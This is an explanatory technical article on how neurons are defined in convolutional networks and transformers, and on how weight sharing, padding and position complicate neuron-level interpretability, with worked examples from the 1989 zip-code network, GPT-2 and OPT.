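# What counts as one neuron in a convolutional network or transformer, and how weight sharing affects interpretability

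## What a neuron is, and how modern networks reuse weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Researchers call these units neurons, after the nerve cells that loosely inspired them. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives into one new number, which the next layer takes as input. In the simplest kind of network, it is clear what counts as one neuron. But convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, and transformers, the design behind today's large language models, apply one set of learned numbers at every position in an image or every piece of a text. "The neuron" can then mean either the learned numbers or any one of their uses. This ambiguity matters most in interpretability research, where researchers try to explain what a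 trained network does by examining its internal parts and must first decide what counts as a part.

### One neuron in a fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from every number in the layer before it. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight (a number that training has set), adds up the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias. It then puts the total through a nonlinearity, a fixed function without which a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear step. For inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, bias $b$ and nonlinearity $f$:

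$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, a course page from Northeastern University, work through an example with no bias and inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gives the products 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which sum to 0.666, and ReLU leaves this sum unchanged. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum for the same inputs is −3.018, so ReLU sets its activation to zero. Each neuron's weights form one row of the layer's weight matrix.

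A neuron's role also depends on the next layer, which multiplies its activation by weights that determine the activation's effect. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) illustrates this with a small network that computes exclusive-or, meaning its output turns on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Both inputs connect with weight +1 to the output unit and to a hidden unit, which sits between input and output. The hidden unit turns on only if its total exceeds 1.5, which happens only when both inputs are on. Its connection to the output has weight −2. With one input on, the hidden unit stays off, and the output unit receives 1, which exceeds its threshold of 0.5, so it turns on. With both on, the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. If the −2 were +2, the hidden unit would still respond to the same inputs, but the network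 would compute plain "or".

A fully connected neuron has one set of incoming weights (counting the bias), one activation for each input to the network, and one set of outgoing weights. Ajeel asked *What is a neuron in a convolutional layer of CNN?* on the forum for the PyTorch programming library, and a user named K. Frank gave the short answer that the word "is not always well defined". Frank then divided the neuron into similar parts, comparing the incoming weights and bias to a nerve cell's dendrites and body, the single number output by the nonlinearity to its axon, and the weights of some later layer to the axon's terminals.

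We can test whether two items are the same neuron by comparing their incoming weights, their activations or their outgoing weights. These three tests agree in a fully connected layer. A layer of 500 neurons has 500 rows of incoming weights, 500 activations for any given input and 500 columns of outgoing weights in the next layer's matrix, matched one to one. The tests can disagree when a network reuses its weights, so we then have to choose among them.

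### Weight sharing

Weight sharing, or weight tying, forces connections at different places in a computation to use the same learned values. A textbook chapter, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives a small example. The pair of weights [−1, 1] slides along a signal that begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 5, subtracting each value from the one after it. The first five outputs are 1, 1, 1, 4 and −2. The same two weights produce every output, so each output measures the signal's slope at a different position.

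Weight sharing goes back at least to the 1980s. Rumelhart and colleagues used it to train a network to tell a block letter T from a block letter C at any position on a grid and in any of four orientations. They arranged the hidden units in a second grid, connected each one to a 3×3 square of the input, and constrained them all to learn the same weights. To do this, they added up the weight changes that the learning rule gave for each unit, then changed every unit's weights by the same amount. Whatever the network learned in one part of the grid therefore applied in every other part. In one run, the shared weights were positive in the center and negative around it, so the protruding end of a T could activate a unit but no C could.

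Designers share weights partly to reduce the number of parameters, the values that training has to determine. *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives the parameter counts for the first layer of the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. That layer would need 105,705,600 parameters if every position had its own weights, but it needs only 34,944 with sharing. Sharing reduces the count by a factor of 3,025 because the layer applies each set of weights at 3,025 image positions (55 × 55).

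Having fewer parameters also makes a network more likely to handle examples it has not seen before, as Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) argued in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. Their network for reading postal codes had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters. Their other reason for sharing weights was that a feature detector that helps in one part of an image will probably help elsewhere, because the distinctive strokes of a distorted digit may have shifted slightly.

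That assumption about the data can fail. The Stanford notes give the example of photographs in which every face is centred, so eyes and hair always appear in the same regions. A designer may then prefer a locally connected layer, which uses a separate set of weights at each position so that each region can learn its own detectors.

### Convolutional layers and transformer layers

A convolutional layer applies its shared weights to small patches of an image. One set of these weights is a filter, or kernel. It covers only a few pixels in width and height but takes in every number stored at each of those pixels: three colour values in the first layer, and in later layers the outputs of all the filters before it. The layer computes the usual weighted sum, bias and nonlinearity on one patch, then does the same on the next. The grid of activations that one filter produces is a channel, or feature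 map. Leaving out the bias and the nonlinearity, the computation is

$$\text{out}[x, y, c'] = \sum_{i,j,c} \text{in}[x+i,\; y+j,\; c]\; w[i, j, c, c']$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the position, $i$ and $j$ run over the patch, $c$ is an input channel and $c'$ an output channel. The output depends on $x$ and $y$. The weights $w$ have no such index, and that absence is the weight sharing. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures the result as a cube of activations, with image position along two sides and the channel, or detector, along the remaining one. Many convolutional networks also contain pooling layers, which shrink each channel by keeping, say, only the largest value in each small block, and they often end in fully connected layers.

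A transformer works on a sequence. For text, software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for images, the tokens are usually patches. Each token position holds a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *NEAT* (2025), which presents a method for finding the neurons in a language model that relate to a given concept, writes a layer as

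$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^l + F_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $A$ comes from attention, the part of the layer that moves information from one token position to another. The term $F$ comes from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; *NEAT* calls it a feed-forward network), which processes each position separately through a hidden layer of neurons. *NEAT* breaks this term down neuron by neuron. In slightly simplified notation,

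$$F_i^l = \sum_k m_{i,k}^l \, v_k^l$$

Here $v_k^l$ holds the outgoing weights of neuron $k$, and $m_{i,k}^l$ is its activation, which the layer computes from the neuron's incoming weights and the current contents of position $i$. As in the convolutional formula, the activation has a position index but the weights do not.

### Shared units and copies

Two terms help distinguish the senses of "neuron". A *shared unit* is one set of incoming weights with its nonlinearity, regardless of where the network applies it. A *copy* is a shared unit applied at one place, with its own input and activation. A neuron in an ordinary fully connected layer is a shared unit with a single copy, so the question of what counts as one neuron doesn't arise there. A shared unit has a copy at every image position in a convolutional layer and at every token in a transformer's MLP layer.

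When a unit has many copies, whether they count as "the same neuron" depends on which test is used. All copies of a shared unit have the same incoming weights by construction, but they usually have different activations because they receive different inputs. Whether they also share outgoing weights depends on what follows the unit. In a transformer's MLP layer, every copy writes to the residual stream through the same $v_k^l$, while a fully connected layer placed directly after a convolutional one gives each copy its own outgoing weights.

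"Shared unit" and "copy" are not standard terms. Published work uses "neuron" for both, and Feucht and Bau describe the disagreement for convolutional networks. They mostly treat a neuron as corresponding to a filter, with a whole feature map as its output. They note that other researchers call the maps channels and use "neuron" for a specific position within a map. The Stanford notes follow this second usage, counting 290,400 neurons in the 2012 ImageNet winner's first layer, which has 96 filters. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* also follows it, listing convolution neurons and convolution channels separately and identifying a neuron by its layer, its two position coordinates and its channel.

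In 1989, Le Cun and colleagues used "neuron" in both senses within a few lines. They first describe scanning the image with "a single neuron" and storing its states in a feature map. They then explain that the process can run in parallel, with the feature map as "a plane of neurons" whose weights must be equal. Both descriptions specify the same computation, so no measurement of the network could show which is right.

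Work on transformers tends to treat the shared unit as the neuron. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the definition of a polysemantic neuron (roughly, one that responds to unrelated concepts) requires large activations for two distinct concepts, each at its own token positions. If each position's copy counted as a separate neuron, those activations could belong to two different neurons, and the definition would no longer correctly identify polysemantic neurons.

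### What interpretability research needs from a unit

Researchers want to describe a unit, intervene on it, and trace its connections to other units. For description, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as a smaller part of a network that can have its own meaning, and allows any function that yields one number per input. Its simplest examples are a single neuron and a single convolutional channel. But a channel is a grid of numbers, so it qualifies only after someone reduces the grid to one number, for instance by averaging it.

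*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that the various objects researchers call "features" have in common the ability to be intervened on: one can change them inside the network and see what happens to the output. Neurons are appealing targets for such interventions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of units for causal analysis, suggests that the neuron may be the smallest meaningful unit in a network, with an activation that is one number in a layer's vector.

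Connections matter because researchers hope to find circuits, small parts of a network's computation that account for a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the MLP neurons of language models. On a standard test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. On questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

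Some researchers question whether the neuron is the right unit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) argues that individual activations are insufficient, and that any way of dividing up a network is a hypothesis that experiments can refute. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that studying neurons one at a time will reveal little if the network stores information in combinations of them. One popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents activations using a few active features from a large learned set. Arora and colleagues found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as those features. This is a good reason not to dismiss neurons, though the finding comes from a limited set of tasks.

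Changing the unit from neurons to sparse autoencoder features does not remove the ambiguity. A sparse autoencoder for a language model typically also runs at every token position, so each feature has one activation per token. Researchers who report switching off a feature or a neuron still need to say whether they did so at one token or at all of them.

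## Convolutional networks: one filter at every image position

The full formula for a convolutional layer adds a bias, a nonlinearity and a step size to the weighted sum:

$$a[x, y, c'] = f\Big(b[c'] + \sum_{i,j,c} \text{in}[sx+i,\; sy+j,\; c]\; w[i, j, c, c']\Big)$$

The indices are the same as before, and the stride $s$ is the number of pixels the filter moves between one patch and the next. With a stride of 1, the layer has a copy of the filter at every pixel, and with a stride of 2, it has one at every second pixel in each direction. A feature map is a one-dimensional array for sound and a three-dimensional one for video (LeCun, 2010), so a position in it is given by one or three numbers instead of two. The colour planes of an input photograph also count as feature maps.

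Fixing $c'$ picks out a shared unit, which consists of one filter's weights and its bias. Fixing $x$ and $y$ as well picks out a copy, which has a single activation for any given image. Fixing $x$ and $y$ but not $c'$ gives a vector of all the filters' activations at one position, which is not a neuron in either sense. The choice between shared unit and copy matters in practice because a researcher who wants a picture of what "the neuron" responds to can optimise an image for a whole channel or for one position in it.

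### The zip-code network of 1989

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) described a predecessor of the postal-code reader with 98,442 connections in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. It had about four times as many free parameters as the later network and is small enough to count by hand. A blog post, *文献翻译:Backpropagation applied to handwritten zip code*, reproduces the paper's text, and four of the paper's authors repeat its counts in a patent (Denker, Howard and colleagues, *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning network for character recognition*).

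The input is a 16×16-pixel grey-scale image of a handwritten digit. The first hidden layer, H1, has 12 filters. Each filter covers a 5×5 patch and moves two pixels at a time, which gives an 8×8 feature map made up of 64 copies of the filter, or 12 × 64 = 768 copies across the layer. Each copy has 25 connections to pixels and one to its bias, so the layer has 768 × 26 = 19,968 connections.

The second hidden layer, H2, also has 12 filters and a stride of 2. Its maps are 4×4, so it has 192 copies. Each copy takes input from 5×5 patches at the same position in eight of the 12 maps in the layer below. Each copy therefore has 200 inputs and a bias, and the layer has 192 × 201 = 38,592 connections. The last two layers are fully connected. H3 has 30 neurons with 192 inputs and a bias each (5,790 connections), and the output layer has 10 neurons, one per digit, with 30 inputs and a bias each (310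 connections).

| Layer | Sets of weights | Copies | Connections | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 12 | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| H2 | 12 | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| H3 | 30 | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 64 | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

The published total of 1,256 units is correct only if it includes the 256 input pixels. Pixels have no incoming weights and compute nothing, so they are not neurons in the sense of the formula. Without them, the network has 1,000 neurons if the copies count separately and 64 if they don't.

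Sharing weights seems to have improved accuracy. The network misread 5.0% of 2,007 test digits, while a fully connected network that the group trained for comparison, with one hidden layer of 40 neurons, misread 8.1%. The fully connected network had 10,690 connections and therefore slightly more free parameters.

### Shared weights with separate biases

H1 has 1,068 parameters, made up of 300 weights (12 filters with 25 weights each) and 768 biases, one for each copy of a filter. The paper and the patent both state that units "do not share their biases". The same holds in H2, which has 2,400 weights (12 × 200) and 192 biases, for a total of 2,592 parameters.

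This makes the zip-code network an early example of one whose neurons are hard to count. It has 1,000 neurons if the bias counts as one of the incoming weights, as it does for a fully connected neuron, because no two copies then have the same incoming weights. It has 64 if only the filter matters.

Separate biases let copies of one filter respond differently to the same patch. Suppose two copies receive identical patches, so that both get a weighted sum of 0.5, and their biases are −0.5 and 0.5. Their totals are 0 and 1. The nonlinearity is a scaled hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve, and with both scale factors set to 1 the activations are 0 and about 0.76. A copy in one corner can therefore require a stronger stroke than a copy in the centre before its activation turns positive. But because the curve always rises, the two copies rank all possible patches in the same order, so the same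 patches activate both copies most.

The successor to the zip-code network dropped the separate bias at each position. Le Cun and colleagues specify that all 576 copies in a first-layer map use the same 26 weights, "including the bias". Modern layers usually do the same, so $b$ in the formula has the index $c'$ and no position. For the zip-code network, it would be $b[x, y, c']$.

### Receptive fields

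A copy's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect the copy. The architecture fixes this region before training, so anyone can work out which pixels it includes without running the network.

In H1 the receptive field is the 5×5 patch. Neighbouring copies are two pixels apart, so their patches share 15 of their 25 pixels. One pen stroke will often affect several adjacent copies, so their activations are far from independent evidence about the image.

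Receptive fields grow with depth. If layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, the width $r_l$ of the receptive field and the distance $d_l$ between neighbouring ones, both in input pixels, follow from the layer before:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,d_{l-1}, \qquad d_l = s_l\, d_{l-1}$$

The calculation starts from single pixels, with $r_0 = d_0 = 1$. For H1, $r = 1 + 4 \times 1 = 5$ and $d = 2$. For H2, $r = 5 + 4 \times 2 = 13$ and $d = 4$. A copy in H2 can therefore respond to a 13×13 region of the 16×16 image, and it shares nine of its 13 pixel columns with the copy beside it.

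In later, deeper networks, the copies' receptive fields overlap almost completely. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) notes that stacked convolutional layers typically have receptive fields several times the size of the input image. A copy in an early layer can fairly be described as the neuron that responds to the top left corner of the image, but deep in such a network, the copy at the top left of the grid can depend on every pixel.

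### Translation equivariance

If the image moves, the feature map moves with it. Le Cun and colleagues put it this way in 1989: shifting the input shifts the result on the feature map and leaves it otherwise unchanged. The current name for this property is translation equivariance. (Translation invariance is stronger, and means that the output does not change at all.)

The formula shows why it holds. Let a new image be the old one moved $d$ pixels to the right, so that $\text{in}'[x, y, c] = \text{in}[x-d, y, c]$. With a stride of 1,

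$$a'[x, y, c'] = f\Big(b[c'] + \sum_{i,j,c} \text{in}[x-d+i,\; y+j,\; c]\; w[i,j,c,c']\Big) = a[x-d, y, c']$$

The activation that was at $x-d$ is now at $x$. The last step works because the weights, bias and nonlinearity don't depend on $x$. This argument covers only shifts, so an ordinary convolutional network has to learn rotated or mirrored versions of a detector as separate filters.

Each assumption in the derivation can fail. The zip-code network breaks the assumption about the bias because it has a separate bias at each position. When a digit moves, the weighted sums in H1 move with it, but a different bias is added to each sum, so the activations do not move exactly. The paper credits the shared weights with building in shift invariance, but in this network the invariance is only approximate.

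Stride adds another condition, because a layer with stride $s$ is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of $s$. In the earlier example, the weights [−1, 1] turned the signal 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 5 into 1, 1, 1, 4 and −2. With a stride of 2, the layer computes only the first, third and fifth of these, which are 1, 1 and −2. Adding a 0 at the front shifts the signal by one place, and the stride-2 outputs become 0, 1 and 4, which are not a shifted copy of the old ones. They now include the 4 produced by the jump from 3 to 7, the largest change in the signal, which the old outputs missed. Adding two zeros instead gives 0, 1, 1 and −2, the old outputs shifted by one place. Strides multiply through a network, so H2 responds predictably only to shifts by multiples of four pixels. Denker and colleagues accepted this loss, reasoning that detecting a feature may need high resolution but recording its position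 does not.

Pooling has the same restriction when it shrinks the map. But it also reduces the effect of small shifts, because a block's maximum stays the same when a strong activation moves within that block.

### What happens at the border

The derivation also assumes that every patch lies inside the image, but near the edge a filter can extend past it. The usual remedy is padding, which surrounds the input with made-up values, most commonly zeros.

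The zip-code network needed a lot of padding for its size. Eight patches of width 5, spaced two pixels apart, span 19 pixels, three more than the image's width. In every H1 map, 28 of the 64 copies therefore have patches that extend past the edge, where the missing pixels take the background value of −1. In each H2 map, 12 of the 16 copies extend past the edge of the H1 maps, where the missing values are 0. Three of the other four take input from H1 copies that used padding, which leaves only one copy in 16 unaffected by it. The successor network placed the 16×16 digit on a 28×28 plane so that its first-layer filters never extended past the input.

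Padding can make the copies' outputs depend on their position, which the formula appears to rule out. For example, suppose a filter with weights [0, 0, 1] slides along a row of five pixels with one zero of padding at each end. Each output equals the pixel to the right of the patch's centre, so the outputs are the second, third, fourth and fifth pixels, followed by a padding zero. The first pixel is never multiplied by the weight of 1. If one pixel in the row has value 1 and the rest are 0, the largest output is 0 when the bright pixel is at the left end and 1 when it is anywhere else. The result depends on where the bright pixel is, even though all the copies have the same weights and taking the maximum discards their positions.

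*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* demonstrated the effect in a trained network with one convolutional layer followed by a maximum over each whole channel. Taking the maximum should erase location, but the network used the image boundary to classify perfectly where in the image a patch lay. The paper also reports that deeper networks in common use can use location far from the edge.

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) measured the position information in two networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They froze the networks' weights and trained a small readout on the feature maps. The readout was a single convolutional layer with a 3×3 filter and no padding of its own. Its target was the same for every image, for instance a smooth ramp from the left edge to the right. Since the target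 did not depend on the picture's content, the readout could succeed only by using position information in the feature maps. As a control, they trained the same readout directly on the pixels.

The table gives the rank correlation between the readout's output and the horizontal ramp, where 1 means a perfect ordering from left to right.

| Input to the readout | Natural photographs | White images | Random noise |
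|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | .012 | .0 | .001 |
| VGG16 feature maps | .742 | .873 | .591 |
| ResNet-152 feature maps | .933 | .994 | .973 |

The white images show the effect of padding most clearly. Without padding, every copy of a filter would receive the same blank patch and produce the same activation, so each channel would be uniform and no readout could tell left from right. With padding, the copies at the border differ because their patches include zeros. This difference affects nearby copies in the next layer and spreads inward layer by layer. When the readout had three layers instead of one, VGG16's correlation rose to .830, but the correlation from raw pixels, the control, was still only .055. Finer patterns were harder to recover. When the target was a set of repeated stripes, ResNet-152's correlation on photographs fell to between .52 and .53.

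A readout of this kind shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Islam and colleagues give one example that suggests use. A network that predicts which parts of a picture stand out tended to choose regions near the centre. After a slight crop, its choice moved, although the objects in view had not changed.

In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) strengthened the case that padding is responsible. They found that zero padding drives the encoding of position and that a network without padding does not develop it. Position information sometimes helped and sometimes hurt across several practical tasks. *Mind the Pad* (2020) documents one harm, in which padding can suppress a filter's activation in particular areas of the feature map and cause an object detector to miss small objects there. One cause is having more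 padding on one side than the other. The zip-code network also has uneven padding, because its three surplus pixels cannot be divided equally between two sides.

These measurements come from VGG16 and ResNet-152, which date from the mid-2010s, but the mechanism needs only zero padding, which is still used. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) attributes the continued use of zero padding to better scores when training and test images come from the same source. The paper estimates that networks devote between 1% and 3% of their complexity to the edge of the data, and it gives a method for finding the neurons involved from their activation patterns. Most zero-padded networks are likely to have a few such filters, so when describing a filter, it is useful to check whether its strongest activations cluster at the border.

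### Two copies under the three tests

Two copies from the same channel pass the test of incoming weights, though in the zip-code network they pass only if the test excludes the bias. This also holds at the image border, because padding changes a copy's inputs but not its weights. The copies usually fail the test of activations, but they pass when their patches match, as two patches of blank paper do.

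Whether two copies have the same outgoing weights depends on the next layer. If that layer is convolutional with a stride of 1, copies away from the border have the same outgoing weights and differ only in which part of the next map they feed. With a stride of 2, neighbouring copies have different outgoing weights. In the zip-code network, H2's filters are five weights wide and move two steps at a time across H1. Away from the border, one H1 copy connects to H2 through the first, third and fifth columns of each filter, while its neighbour to the right connects through only the second and fourth. The two copies share no outgoing weights, but copies two steps apart have identical ones.

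Copies of a filter are not interchangeable just because their weights match. A stricter check than comparing weights is to swap the activations of two copies and see whether anything later in the network changes.

| What follows the channel | Same outgoing weights? | Does a swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, stride 1 | Yes, away from the border | Usually |
| Convolution, stride 2 | Only an even number of steps apart in each direction | Usually |
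| Average over separate small blocks | Yes | Not within a block |
| Average over the whole channel | Yes | No |
| Fully connected layer | No | Usually |

The copies of a filter are all interchangeable only when the network averages over the whole channel, as many image classifiers do just before their final layer. A fully connected layer treats each copy separately. Each of the 192 copies in H2 has its own 30 outgoing weights, one for every neuron in H3, which makes 5,760 weights in total. Treating all the copies in a map alike would take 360. The extra weights let the network use position. For example, a filter that detects horizontal strokes can count towards a 7 when the stroke is at the top of the image and towards a 2 when it is at the bottom. Calling that filter "a horizontal stroke detector" describes what all 16 copies respond to, but a researcher has to work out each copy's effect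 on the network's answer separately.

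## Transformers: one neuron at every token

In a transformer's MLP layer, the activation of neuron $k$ at token position $t$ is

$$a[t, k] = f\Big(b[k] + \sum_{c} \text{in}[t, c]\; w[c, k]\Big)$$

where $\text{in}[t, c]$ is coordinate $c$ of the vector at that position. (In most current models, this vector is the residual stream after a rescaling step called normalization.) Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer with vectors of 512 numbers, 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer and ReLU as the nonlinearity. In their words, the layer acts on each position "separately and identically".

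### A convolution with a patch of one token

This formula is a special case of the one for convolutional layers. Replace the two image coordinates with a single position $t$, set the stride to 1 and shrink the patch to one position, so that the sum over the patch has only the term $i = 0$:

$$a[t, c'] = f\Big(b[c'] + \sum_{c} \text{in}[t, c]\; w[0, c, c']\Big)$$

The result is the MLP formula with $c'$ in place of $k$. The coordinates of the residual stream are the input channels, and one neuron's activations along the text form an output channel. Vaswani and colleagues describe the whole MLP layer as "two convolutions with kernel size 1". The first turns 512 channels into 2,048, and the second turns them back into 512. *SqueezeBERT* (2020), which applies ideas from efficient vision networks to language models, extends the equivalence to the layers that prepare the inputs to attention.

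The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) demonstrates the sharing with a few lines of code that put the same vector of four ones at three positions. The MLP returns the same eight numbers at all three.

A patch of one token also gives an MLP layer more symmetry than a wider filter would. The layer is equivariant to any reordering of positions, so if the vectors at positions 2 and 5 trade places, their activations do too. A wider filter is equivariant to shifts but not to other rearrangements, because each activation depends on neighbouring positions. The MLP layer also needs no padding, since a patch of one token never extends past the end of the text.

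Because an MLP layer shares its weights across tokens, it has no information of its own about word order, so transformers have to supply it some other way. Vaswani and colleagues add a vector of sines and cosines, whose values depend only on position, to each token's vector. They got nearly identical results when the model learned the position vectors instead. Many newer models build position into the attention calculation.

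### Counting the neurons in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 shared units. Each unit has 768 incoming weights, a bias and 768 outgoing weights. There is one copy of each unit per token, so a five-token prompt produces 184,320 copies and the maximum input of 1,024 tokens produces 37,748,736.

Research on GPT-2 normally counts a neuron once, not once per token. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) counted 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium. They tested whether models trained from different random starting points develop the same neurons. Separately trained models have different weights, so they compared activations instead of incoming weights. They recorded every neuron on 100 million tokens and looked for pairs in different models whose activations rose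 and fell together. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed their threshold. Each neuron in this comparison is a shared unit, represented by 100 million activations, one from its copy at each token.

### How these copies differ from those of an image filter

The zip-code network always had 64 copies of each first-layer filter, because its fully connected layers required a 16×16 image. A language model accepts texts of any length up to a limit, so a neuron may have five copies for one prompt and 1,024 for the next. This difference is partly a matter of custom, since a network made only of convolutional layers can also process images of different sizes, which changes its number of copies.

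Position is less informative in a text than in an image. The pixel in the third row and fifth column always lies near the top left corner and has the same neighbours, whereas the fifth token can be a verb, a comma or the second half of a long word. Adding a word at the beginning of a text also shifts every later token. A neuron's copies at position 5 in two texts share their weights and perhaps a position vector, but the tokens there need not have anything linguistic in common. Vision transformers are closer to the convolutional case, since each token comes from a fixed part of the image.

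Transformers and convolutional networks also differ in which inputs can affect a copy of a neuron. The MLP calculation uses only one token's vector, so any information about other tokens must already have reached that vector through attention. Attention adds to each position a weighted average of vectors computed from other positions, and the weights depend on how well the contents match. A convolutional network's architecture fixes each copy's receptive field. In a transformer, the architecture determines only which positions attention may use, and the text determines how much each one counts.

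Attention also reaches much further than convolution. In a convolutional network for text with filters three tokens wide, each layer extends a copy's receptive field by one token in each direction, so the first of 1,024 tokens can't affect a copy at the last token until layer 1,023. In a transformer, the first token can affect that copy in the first layer.

GPT-2 and most other language models also order a neuron's copies through causal masking, which limits attention at each position to that position and earlier ones. The copy at the first position depends on one token, while the copy at position 1,000 can depend on a thousand. Changing the last word of a text doesn't change any activation at earlier positions. The mask prevents a model in training from copying the next token from the input instead of learning to predict it. Convolutional copies have no such order because their patches usually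 extend in all directions. Vision transformers usually have no causal mask, and neither does the encoder of the original transformer, which processes the sentence to be translated.

When a model generates text, it also computes the copies at different times. Suppose GPT-2 continues a 20-token prompt with 100 new tokens. The first pass computes 20 copies of every neuron at once and produces the first new token. That token becomes position 21, where the next pass computes one more copy of every neuron. After 99 of these extra passes, each neuron has had 119 copies, since the last new token needs no processing. The causal mask prevents new tokens from changing earlier activations, so the software does not have to recompute them. A language model therefore processes the prompt like Le Cun and colleagues' plane of neurons, and generates text like their single scanning neuron.

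Every copy of an MLP neuron in a standard transformer also has the same outgoing weights, whereas strides and fully connected layers can give copies of a neuron in a convolutional network different outgoing weights.

The copies can still have very different effects, because each one writes to its own position and later attention layers determine how much of that reaches other positions. No attention follows the neurons in the last layer, so each copy there affects only the prediction at its own position. For example, when GPT-2 small predicts the token after a 1,024-token text, 3,142,656 copies in the last layer (3,072 neurons at 1,023 earlier positions) have no effect on that prediction. Swapping the activations of two copies will therefore usually change the result, which is a good reason to treat them as separate nodes in a circuit, as Arora and colleagues do.

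### The same word twice

In the sentence "I saw the dog, the cat and a bird", the word "the" is the third token and also the sixth, after the comma. Gurnee and colleagues found a GPT-2 neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a neuron can respond differently to the two occurrences of "the".

Both positions start with the same word vector, though their position vectors differ. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 when the token is "the", and that attention in an earlier layer sets the second coordinate to 1 when the previous token is a comma. The third token then has the coordinates (1, 0) and the sixth has (1, 1). A neuron with weights 0 and 2 and a bias of −1 gets these totals:

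$$0 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 - 1 = -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$$

With ReLU, the activations are 0 and 1. GPT-2 uses a smoother nonlinearity called GeLU, which gives about −0.16 and 0.84. The word and the weights are the same both times, and the difference comes entirely from what attention added to the vector.

Other neurons don't depend on the context. If the weights are 2 and 0, with the same bias, both totals are 1 and the two copies agree. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found many neurons like this in OPT, a family of language models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron a token detector if at least 95% of its activations came from at most five tokens and it activated at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens occurred. The largest model had 5,351 of them. One responded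 to "he", "him" and "himself" in various spellings. You can predict whether any copy of a token detector will be active almost entirely from the token at its position, except perhaps at the start of a text, which the researchers left out of the calculation.

### Neurons that respond to position

Voita and colleagues also found neurons for which the position matters more than the word. They ran OPT models on 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. OPT uses ReLU, so they could simply record whether each copy was active (above zero) or not. They then measured how much a token's position tells one about whether the neuron is active there. If $p_t$ is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is active at position $t$, and $p$ is the average of $p_t$ over all $T$ positions, the measure is

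$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p_t \log\frac{p_t}{p} + (1-p_t)\log\frac{1-p_t}{1-p}\right]$$

A neuron scores 0 if it is equally likely to be active at every position, and $\log 2$ (about 0.69 with natural logarithms) if it is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second. The researchers classed neurons that scored above 0.05 as positional.

Some neurons in the smaller models switched on and off at regular intervals, at the same positions whatever the text was about. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model had ten strong examples. Their active ranges had similar shapes, shifted relative to one another, and together they covered every position, with none of the ten redundant. For such a neuron, the copy at a given position is nearly always on or nearly always off. Because the text hardly affects it, explaining the neuron in terms of words would fail.

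These oscillating neurons were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models had none. Their positional neurons followed broader patterns, such as being inactive past a certain position. Voita and colleagues also trained two small models, one with position vectors and one without. The one without them still developed strongly positional neurons, though no oscillating ones. Causal masking is a likely source of its position information, since later positions draw on more tokens.

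Gurnee and colleagues found that GPT-2 also has neurons that track absolute position. These results show that copies of one neuron can differ systematically by position. But they are weak evidence about how common this is in current models, because GPT-2 and OPT give each position its own learned vector and many newer models do not.

### Large activations at the first token

When Voita and colleagues searched for token detectors, they excluded the start-of-text marker because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) then reported in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few values inside language models can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these values appeared in two fixed coordinates of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

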